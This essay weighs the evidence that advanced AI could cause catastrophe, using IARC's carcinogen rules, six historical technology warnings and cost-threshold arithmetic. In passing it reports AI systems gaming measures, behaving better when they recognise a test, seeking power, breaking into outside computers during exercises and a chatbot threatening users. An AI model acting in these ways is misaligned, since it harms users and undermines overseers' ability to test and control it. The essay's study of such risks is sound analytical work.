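The mechanistic evidence mostly concerns ten characteristics of known human carcinogens, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system. IARC treats one of them, oxidative stress, with caution when it appears alone, because substances that do not cause cancer can also produce it. The agency can also disregard tumours in animals if there is strong evidence that the mechanism behind them does not operate in people. Its classifications describe the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the risk.

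The other two kinds of evidence can raise a rating, as they did for PFOA, a chemical used in non-stick coatings. AIHA (2016), an American association of workplace-health specialists, reported that IARC had classed PFOA as "possibly carcinogenic", with limited human evidence linking it to cancers of the testis and kidney. In November 2023 a new working group moved it to the top category, although the human evidence was still limited.

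IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025) explains the decision. Four studies had linked PFOA to kidney cancer, but three covered partly overlapping populations, and two other populations showed no overall increase. The animal evidence was sufficient because one well-conducted study found more tumours in both male and female rats. The mechanistic evidence was strong because PFOA changed gene regulation in exposed people and weakened their immune systems, leading to more infections and poorer vaccine responses. A related chemical, PFOS, also had strong mechanistic evidence, but the animal evidence was limited and the human evidence inadequate, so the group called it only "possibly carcinogenic".

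*Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024), a commentary, argues that IARC overstated the evidence that the two chemicals cause cancer. It calls the associations with cancer in people weak and inconsistent.

IARC did not design these rules for AI, but they suggest how far indirect evidence could take the catastrophe claim. There has been no catastrophe, so the counterpart of human evidence is inadequate. There is also no counterpart to cancer in laboratory rats, because no experiment has produced even a small-scale AI takeover. The remaining evidence concerns mechanisms. If experiments consistently showed, in several kinds of AI system, that gaming a measure leads to wider misbehaviour, the claim could reach the "possibly" category. The present results are inconsistent, so by IARC's definitions the mechanistic evidence is limited and the claim is "not classifiable".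 The agency stresses that this category is not a finding of safety.

The comparison makes the pessimists' case look stronger than it is in one respect. IARC drew its ten characteristics from substances that scientists already knew to cause cancer in people. AI researchers have no list of systems that caused catastrophes, so they have to choose their warning signs in some other way. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) bases its signs on an analogy with harmful human conduct. The signs are motives that conflict with what people intend, the ability to act on those motives, and behaviour that weakens outside control. If the analogy is poor, all of these signs could be present in a safe AI system or missing from a dangerous one.

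### Four kinds of evidence about AI

Triangulation requires the approaches to address one question, so nobody can apply it to the whole catastrophe claim at once. A narrower question is whether far more capable AI systems will have dangerous aims, such as gaining power that people did not mean to give them. Four kinds of evidence bear on it:

| Evidence | Likely bias | Effect on apparent risk | Assumption |
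|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Worried people write much of it | Raises it | Capable systems will pursue goals consistently |
| Laboratory experiments | Researchers build scenarios to provoke bad behaviour | Raises it | Present systems are a guide to future ones |
| | Models may recognise a test and behave better | Lowers it | |
| Incidents in use | Companies investigate their own products, and some incidents go unnoticed | Mostly lowers it | Present systems are a guide to future ones |
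| Expert judgement | Worried people are more likely to enter the field | Raises it | The theory and experiments are sound |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found the theoretical case stronger than the empirical one. There were already many examples of AI systems gaming a badly specified goal, and some had done harm. An AI system used in health care in 2019 judged how ill patients were by predicting what their care would cost. It rated Black patients as less ill than they were, because unequal access to care meant less money was spent on treating them. For power-seeking, Hadshar cited formal proofs that many goals make it worthwhile to keep options open, but she knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power in the real world because its goals had gone wrong.

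Her interviews show how much the four kinds of evidence depend on one another. She spoke to six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, and no sceptics. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, guessed that theoretical arguments made up 60 per cent of the case and examples 40 per cent. Another agreed that what AI systems could do at the time was unimportant to their view. Because such opinions rest largely on theory, counting them as separate evidence mostly means counting the theory twice.

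Krakovna also pointed out that several of the arguments depend on the assumption that systems are goal-directed. A system must be goal-directed at every stage to learn the wrong goal in training, hide it from its trainers and later seek power to achieve it. If capable systems turn out to be more like collections of habits, all these arguments fail. Having arguments from many authors does not solve this problem, because they can share the same assumption. Uuk and colleagues describe one account by Ajeya Cotra, who expects ordinary training methods to encourage misaligned goals and power-seeking, and another by Joseph Carlsmith, who argues from first principles that systems could seek power to achieve their goals. Both accounts depend on systems having goals.

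Researchers have added many experiments since 2023. *SysAdmin* (2026), which measures power-seeking in leading models, treats earlier laboratory studies as simulations of tendencies that could contribute to a loss of control, not as examples of such a loss. Summerfield and colleagues warn that the subject invites motivated reasoning, although they do not consider scheming impossible or even unlikely in future models.

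Evidence from real use has also grown. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reports that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users, though this doesn't show how serious the incidents are. The cases in which Claude models broke into outside computers come closer to the evidence of power-seeking that Hadshar could not find. But her definition of power-seeking requires a problem with the system's objectives, and according to Anthropic, those models were only pursuing the exercises it had set. Computer Weekly reports that Bengio and colleagues concluded in their February assessment that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they might become able to.

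Evidence from incidents is valuable partly because it is probably biased in the opposite direction from the experiments. Researchers who build scenarios to provoke failures will tend to find them, while a company has commercial reasons to play down its own products' failures. The direction of the bias is less clear for Anthropic, because it also warns the public about AI.

### How much of this is one argument

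The evidence is strongest for the modest claim that training on an imperfect measure can produce behaviour nobody wanted. Theory predicts this, controlled experiments produce it, and it has happened in products that people use. It is hard to think of one bias that would explain all three kinds of evidence.

The four kinds of evidence for the claim that far more capable systems will have dangerous aims amount to about two independent lines. The theory depends on consistent goals, the experiments and incidents both depend on the future resembling the present, and experts mostly draw on the other three kinds of evidence. With the invented figures used earlier, four positive lines would give a ratio of about 20 if their assumptions were all separate and 3.3 if they shared one. Counting the theory as one line, the experiments and incidents as two that share an assumption, and expert opinion as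 adding nothing gives 2.1 × 2.9 = 6.1. Even this figure is too high, because the experimental results are mixed.

Experts have only the theory to reason from when they assess the last step, from a loss of control to a catastrophe. The pessimists have one argument about this step, and many people have made it.

The sceptics' evidence also rests on a shared assumption. They point out that earlier inventions did not wipe out humanity and that present AI systems mostly do as people ask. Both facts are reassuring only if far more capable systems resemble what came before.

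Researchers could make the evidence more independent by planning how they collect it. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods and interpreting the results together. One useful experiment would test Hadshar's suggestion that language models may express a desire for power only because their training text contains similar language. Researchers could train one copy of a model on ordinary text and a second on the same text without any stories or essays about rogue AI, then give both the same tasks. The power-seeking should mostly disappear from the second copy if it is imitation, but remain if it comes from pursuing a goal.

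They could also adapt the pigeon test by counting something that dangerous aims would not cause, such as melodramatic speeches about freedom. If a scenario increased these speeches as much as it increased escape attempts, the model would probably be reproducing a familiar story.

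## Checking the standard against earlier warnings about new technologies

Six of scientists' earlier warnings about new technologies would have failed the full climate standard when they were first given, because nobody had yet observed the predicted harm. One concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that factories were already making in huge quantities. The other five concerned things that nobody had built, or that existed only as prototypes or early experiments.

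### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen. If each heated region released enough energy to ignite the next, the reaction would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the bomb's designers, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to the magazine Nautilus, and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

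Teller and two colleagues then studied the problem in more detail and completed a report in 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes its summary. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, because the reaction can spread only if the gain is larger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that every collision would cause a reaction.

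Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gained. To start a reaction at all, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature. Heating the nuclei in the ball would take about 6 × 10³² million electronvolts of energy, and a kilogram of bomb fuel releases about 5 × 10²⁶. The bomb would therefore have to burn (6 × 10³²) ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 1.2 million kilograms of fuel, whereas the Nagasaki bomb burned about one kilogram.

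The warning that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere was wrong, and physicists could show this from known physics and deliberately pessimistic guesses. Under the climate standard they would also have gone ahead with the bomb, but they could have dismissed the danger without calculating anything. Teller and his colleagues admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Bomb physicists could also overlook important reactions. In 1954, American designers failed to allow for one in a form of lithium, and a bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15.

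### Supersonic aircraft and the ozone layer

By early 1971 the United States was developing a supersonic airliner, and Britain and France were flying prototypes of Concorde. These aircraft cruise in the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Government advisers worried mainly about water vapour from the engines. According to an influential 1970 study, they could neglect the nitrogen oxides that are also in the exhaust.

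That March, two scientists told a government panel that nitrogen oxides from a large fleet would remove only 1.8 per cent of the ozone. The chemist Harold Johnston noticed that they had used a reaction rate 10,000 times too high. With the correct rate and a new measurement of another reaction, he calculated a loss of 49 per cent. Johnston concluded in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, a laboratory report on a fleet of 500 aircraft, that the effect was too large to neglect. He was less sure of its size, because his estimates ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on where in the stratosphere the gases ended up.

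Ten years later, Johnston (1981) described in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* how the forecast had changed. A group at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory had repeatedly calculated how the same quantity of nitrogen oxides would affect ozone, using the latest chemistry each time. In 1972 it calculated a 33 per cent loss, in 1975 a 10 per cent loss, from 1977 to mid-1980 a gain, and in 1981 a loss of about 5 per cent. During the period of predicted gains, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues wrote in a NASA assessment that realistic fleets should cause no concern. A later IPCC report, *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, again predicted a loss, and found that with cleaner engines most of it would come from water vapour, the advisers' original worry.

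A burst of particles from the sun in August 1972 provided a partial test. It created large amounts of nitrogen oxides high above the Arctic, and a satellite recorded a clear fall in ozone there. A model using the chemistry as understood in 1980 reproduced that fall fairly well. At the lower altitudes where the aircraft would have flown, the best available test was the nuclear explosions of 1961–62, but these should have removed at most 4 per cent of the ozone, too little to distinguish from natural variation.

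Congress stopped funding the American airliner in March 1971, mainly because of its cost and noise. Johnston published his warning in *Science* months later. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, so nobody has tested the forecast for a large fleet. Johnston thought that the science of 1971 could not prove the aircraft safe or unsafe, but gave ample grounds for an environmental study. The government paid for a study, which took about four years. If officials had required climate-style evidence before taking the warning seriously, they would have had no reason to begin the study.

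### CFCs, a product already in use

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in *Nature* in June 1974. Manufacturers were then making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types, largely for spray cans and refrigerators. James Lovelock had already detected one of the two in the air over the remote Atlantic. Molina and Rowland reasoned that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks these gases down, so they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and passes it to another oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine free to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

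Chemists had measured the main reactions in laboratories, but nobody had observed any ozone loss in the atmosphere. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually remove about 7 per cent of the ozone, with a range of 2 to 20 per cent. Regulators banned CFCs from nearly all American spray cans in 1978, which was easier because cheap substitutes existed. The Academy's estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979 and fell to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

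In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause, but they had not predicted the Antarctic hole, which depends on reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the hole to chlorine. They later agreed to end production almost completely.

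A regulator who insisted on observed harm would have waited until 1985, seven years after the ban on spray cans. The delay would have had lasting effects, because one of the main CFCs stays in the air for about 100 years on average. About e^(−41/100) = 0.66 tonnes of each tonne released in 1985 would still be there today.

### Recombinant DNA and the rules that scientists relaxed

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to suspend the riskiest experiments. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to continue the work under strict guidelines. According to the Congressional Research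 Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), these guidelines influenced the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research.

The scientists at Asilomar had no cases of illness to study. They set the strictness of containment for each kind of experiment by their best guess of its risk, and expected to revise the rules as they learned more. Later experiments were reassuring. For example, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) now proposes replacing the rules with a policy that covers all biohazards but makes low-risk research easier.

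Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, so the warning about it seems to have been mostly wrong. Applying the climate standard would have spared laboratories a few years of delay. But scientists in 1975 could not have known the delay was unnecessary, and they found out partly through experiments they ran under the rules.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build copies of themselves. If one escaped, its copies might consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Drexler supposed that a machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. At that rate, the number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, so a single machine would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, and the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

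The arithmetic is right, but nobody had a working design for such a machine, let alone a prototype. Bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves, but competitors and a lack of food soon stop them. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical arms could not assemble molecules atom by atom, and Drexler replied that his proposal did not depend on the kind of arm Smalley described. Neither had an experiment that could settle the matter. In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could make such machines. Drexler himself wrote that year that nanotechnology factories would not need machines that could replicate in the wild. Governments did not ban the research, and nobody has built a replicator.

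Philosophers disagreed about how much attention such scenarios deserved. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists who debate distant technologies, especially ones that might remove human physical and mental limits. The physicist Richard Jones explains the criticism in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*. A writer begins by saying that *if* molecular machines are possible, *then* certain consequences will follow. The consequences seem urgent, and the discussion moves on to how people should respond, as though somebody had shown the machines were possible. Nordmann added that "ethical concern is a scarce resource", which people should not spend on incredible futures while present developments need attention.

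Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008) that avoiding scenarios because they are too speculative would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. If an outcome is bad enough, it can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. The philosopher Grunwald takes a middle position and accepts speculation as long as people make clear how much knowledge supports it.

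The bomb calculation supports Roache, since the physicists had to speculate before they knew what to calculate. But Teller's colleagues immediately checked the premise of that speculation, whereas much of the discussion of grey goo assumed that the nanomachines could be built.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested a way to choose among merely possible dangers, since there are far too many to prepare for them all. He first checks whether the opposite choice carries an equally plausible danger. For example, building a bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but so might not building it. Nobody has reason to think one more likely than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out. Hansson gives more weight to a possible danger when it comes from something new and untested, when the harm would have no limit in space or time, and when it would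 disturb a complex system, such as the atmosphere, that people may not be able to restore.

People applying Hansson's rules would have dismissed the bridge and looked into CFCs. They would also have looked into grey goo, which would be new, unlimited and destructive to ecosystems. The rules therefore help people decide what to investigate, but they cannot replace the investigation.

### Mirror bacteria

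Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that such a bacterium could cause unprecedented and irreversible harm. They thought nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade.

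Their argument has several steps:

- *Construction.* Chemists can already make some large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, and other researchers are learning to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Combining the two methods could produce a mirror cell.
- *Food.* Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror version could too.
- *Infection.* Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut up for the immune system to inspect, and did not reliably cause the body to make antibodies.
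- *Spread.* Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

Most of the 38 were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they did not claim that a catastrophe was likely. They said nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerged. They saw little benefit in making the bacteria and wanted no new limits on most research into mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs.

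The basic idea had appeared by 1992, when a letter to *Science* warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks*). The warning had little effect for three decades, and funders supported some mirror-life projects as recently as 2019. The 2024 group added a detailed technical analysis while the necessary methods were advancing.

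Other scientists dispute parts of that analysis. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, the biochemist David Perrin points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and says that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records comments from participants in a September 2025 workshop that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking and that opinions vary. One participant suggested drawing a red line at a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins. Another thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

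Funders and governments have acted anyway. According to ECOticias, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funding organisations refused to fund such work. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Stopping privately funded work would require a new law. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology considers the policy's categories too broad, though the society's objection concerns infectious disease research generally.

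Officials thus restricted an unbuilt technology about 19 months after the warning, without any observed harm. They accepted a plausible mechanism, some supporting experiments and the lack of a good reason to go ahead, and didn't ask the 38 scientists to prove the danger. Researchers can also keep testing the argument safely without building a mirror cell, for instance by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

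### Which parts of the warnings scientists had tested

The six cases differ most in how much of the path from the technology to the harm scientists had already tested.

| Warning | State of the technology | Tested part | Conjectural part | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere, 1942 | Unbuilt | How hot gases lose energy | How readily nitrogen nuclei react | No ignition |
| Supersonic aircraft, 1971 | Prototypes | Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone | Where the exhaust would go; size of the fleet | No large fleet |
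| CFCs, 1974 | In mass use | Chlorine destroys ozone; CFCs build up in the air | Size and place of the loss | Ozone loss confirmed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Early experiments | Bacteria can carry foreign genes | Altered bacteria would spread disease | No known epidemic |
| Nanomachines, 1986 | Unbuilt | Living cells can replicate | Machines could do the same, and faster | Unbuilt |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Unbuilt, though some parts exist | Mirror proteins often escape immune defences | A whole cell could survive, infect and spread | Unbuilt |

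The two ozone warnings, about supersonic aircraft and CFCs, rested on chemical reactions that anyone with the right equipment could measure. Critics could therefore find errors, including one by a factor of 10,000, and the forecasts changed as the measurements improved. The changes in the CFC forecasts did not mean that the warning was false, although a sceptic in 1978 might have taken similar changes in the supersonic aircraft forecasts as proof that the whole subject was guesswork.

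With CFCs, scientists could also measure a product that people were already releasing, and its effects would have become visible eventually even if nobody had acted. People who warn about an unbuilt technology have neither advantage. At best, they can test its parts, as biologists are doing with mirror molecules.

### Why the cases give no success rate

Of the six warnings, scientists confirmed the one about CFCs, and those about the atmosphere and recombinant DNA seem to have been wrong. Nobody knows about the other three. The success rate would be 1 in 6 (17 per cent) if all three were false and 4 in 6 (67 per cent) if all three were true.

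Even a complete count of the warnings people remember would be misleading, because true and false warnings are not equally likely to be remembered. Suppose, with invented figures, that scientists have issued 1,000 warnings about new technologies and 20 were true. Historians write about 15 of the true ones, because they mattered, and 15 of the 980 false ones, because they make good stories. A reader of those histories would find that half the warnings came true, when the real figure was 2 per cent. Sceptics who collect only embarrassing predictions make the opposite mistake and underestimate how often warnings come true.

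Precautions also change the outcomes. If nobody builds a mirror bacterium, nobody will learn whether it would have been deadly. CFCs are a partial exception, because scientists understand the chemistry well enough to simulate what would have happened without restrictions. In 2009, NASA researchers estimated that if CFC production had kept growing, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

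### Where the AI warnings belong

Pessimists can argue that an AI catastrophe is most like the mirror-bacteria case. Researchers already have early versions of the technology to experiment on, and some of the people who know it best have become worried. The harm would also meet Hansson's conditions, since the systems would be new and nothing would obviously limit the damage. The AI case is stronger in one respect, because AI companies are openly trying to build more capable systems, while The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that scientists who co-wrote the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

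Sceptics can reply that the AI forecast is more like the nanomachine case. Stories in which an AI rapidly improves itself resemble Drexler's doubling machines, because the growth is easy to calculate if you assume that nothing will slow it down. The later steps in these stories assume that the earlier ones have worked, which is the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann criticised. Hansson's search for a danger on the other side is also a problem for the pessimists, since Cowen and others argue that AI could prevent catastrophes as well as cause them. The mere possibility of disaster therefore isn't enough, and each side needs evidence that its possibility is more likely.

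The comparison with nanomachines fails for AI capability because AI systems already exist and have improved quickly for years, whereas Drexler's critics could point out that nobody had built even a crude replicator. The claim about dangerous aims is closer to the mirror-bacteria warning, because researchers have shown that flawed training can produce behaviour nobody wanted. But the claim is less well supported than that warning. Biologists know why reversing a molecule's shape should hinder an immune system, and have tested this on real mirror proteins, while nobody has a comparably reliable account of how an AI system's aims will change as it becomes more capable.

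The step from a loss of control to extinction is still most like the grey goo warning about nanomachines. People can describe ways it might happen, but they cannot measure a reaction rate, as Johnston did, or test a component, as immunologists can. Because the catastrophe claim is true only if every part of it is true, it is currently weaker than the ozone and mirror-bacteria warnings but stronger than the grey goo warning.

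## Matching the strength of evidence to the action proposed

American regulators banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans before anyone had observed ozone loss, partly because cheap substitutes existed. If they had tried to ban refrigerators on the same evidence, people could reasonably have asked for more proof. Hill made a similar point with examples of a morning-sickness drug, a factory oil and cigarettes. How much evidence we should require for a proposal about AI likewise depends on the burden it would impose and the harm that would result if we were wrong.

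### Rudner's belt buckles

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version of this argument in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength of evidence required should depend on how serious a mistake would be. People should be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that their bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

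Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who have to act, because the same finding can matter for many decisions and no single standard of proof suits them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability, say 3 per cent, has already accepted the claim that this figure is right.

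Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the whole of research. A pathologist looking at a borderline slide of a rat's liver has to decide whether to record a tumour, and either choice could be a mistake. AI researchers face the same problem when they decide whether an ambiguous answer from a model counts as deception. Douglas also argued that the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence people demand, but are not evidence themselves. How terrible extinction would be is a good reason to investigate the risk, but does not make it more likely.

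### Working out the threshold

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of a measure against it, and *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *r*)*pL*, plus the cost *C*. The measure is worth taking when the saving, *rpL*, is greater than *C*, which means when:

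*p* > *C* ÷ (*rL*)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, so that *rL* = 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worth taking when the probability of the catastrophe is above 1 ÷ 100, or 1 per cent. If it costs 0.05 units, the threshold falls to 0.05 ÷ 100, or 0.05 per cent.

The table applies the formula to four invented measures. It uses the median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which were 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

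| Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Worth it at 3%? | Worth it at 0.38%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | No | No |
| 20 | 50% | 4% | No | No |

On these figures, the two groups should disagree about only one of the four measures. Better evidence about the probability would be most useful for that one.

The table also shows that *r* matters as much as *p*, since a measure that works a tenth as well needs a probability ten times as high. Nobody has good figures for *r* either. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is still limited. Anyone who demands strong evidence of the danger should therefore also ask for evidence that the remedy works, and so should those who propose it.

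### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applies similar reasoning to public debate about AI. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes a *Nature* editorial that called warnings of extinction "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss AI's present harms instead. Price thinks its editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the concerns of leading AI scientists with the certainty that such high stakes require.

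Price concludes that the burden of proof is uneven. Wrongly dismissing a real danger of extinction would be far worse than worrying about a false one, so people who want to set the danger aside need a much stronger case. He says that anyone who finds this unfair to one side has not understood risk management. He borrows Douglas's example of emergency departments, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

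Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather. The day before the launch, they argued for a delay. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected angrily.

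NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster on a shuttle flight, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), *Challenger*'s nine earlier successes had encouraged people to neglect the warnings. But those successes were weak evidence, because nine safe flights in a row were likely under either figure. The chance was 0.99⁹, or about 91 per cent, if the engineers were right, and almost 100 per cent if the management's figure was right. This gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in the management's favour.

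The comparison with AI has limits, some of which Price admits. The engineers had helped to design the part they were worried about, and an institution was responsible for hearing their advice. They also had a specific mechanism and data on cold seals, while AI researchers have nothing as precise for extinction.

Price suggests commercial flying as a guide to acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. In the example above, where *rL* is 100, a risk of 1 in 10 million would justify spending only 100 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.00001 units. Each measure against a danger still has to meet its own threshold, even when the danger exceeds Price's low threshold for taking it seriously.

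### Tiny probabilities, backfiring measures and coercion

Critics of this reasoning point out that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. If somebody claims that a catastrophe would cause a loss of a trillion units instead of 1,000, the probability needed to justify a measure that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk falls to 1 in 100 billion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, because a stranger could demand your wallet by promising a large enough reward or threatening a large enough punishment.

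Price accepts that this is a reasonable point and gives two answers. The first is that any practical response has to rely partly on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which excludes the stranger. The second is that the objection is not really relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

The second answer rebuts the claim that AI policy rests on one chance in a trillion, since even the superforecasters' median is about 1 in 260. But a claimed probability can be large without being well supported, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that these figures are only feelings. Price answers a similar complaint by saying that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but it is also a reason to test whether a decision would still be justified if the estimate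 were much lower. The cheapest measure in the table would still be worthwhile if the superforecasters' figure were seven times too high, since 0.38 per cent divided by 7 is about 0.054 per cent.

A measure can also backfire. For example, strict rules in one country might move AI development to a less careful one. Suppose a measure has a 70 per cent chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by a tenth. On average it removes (0.7 × 0.1) − (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.04 of the risk, so a measure costing 1 unit needs a probability of catastrophe above 1 ÷ (0.04 × 1,000), or 2.5 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. If it is equally likely to cut or raise the risk by a tenth, *r* is zero and no probability of catastrophe can justify it. A greater danger also makes a harmful measure worse, so it doesn't always strengthen the case for acting, although pessimists sometimes write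 as though it does.

According to the objection from coercion, a person can buy insurance on a hunch, but a government that orders a company to stop work, and fines it if it refuses, should give reasons that the company and the public can examine. An expert's private estimate of 10 per cent does not meet this requirement if nobody else can check how the expert reached it. Douglas's courtroom example supports the objection, because courts demand strong proof when the state is about to use force against somebody.

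Supporters of regulation can account for some of this by counting lost freedom as part of *C*. They can also publish their assumptions, allow appeals and give a rule an expiry date. But none of these steps turns a guess into evidence, so the objection remains strong against bans and long pauses. It is much weaker against a rule that makes companies report what they already know, because that gives the public more to examine.

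### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, and said regulation must follow empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

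Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made this case more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also in 2024. They argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before committing heavily. They wanted researchers to map the risks, measure the marginal risk of each, list possible policies, and plan how governments should respond to different conditions.

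Casper and colleagues object that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to collect. Companies know most about their own systems and choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Slow or indirect harms are also harder to measure than a model's score on a test, and a danger without precedent has no record. A government that acts only on existing evidence will tend to neglect all of these problems.

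They also argue that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

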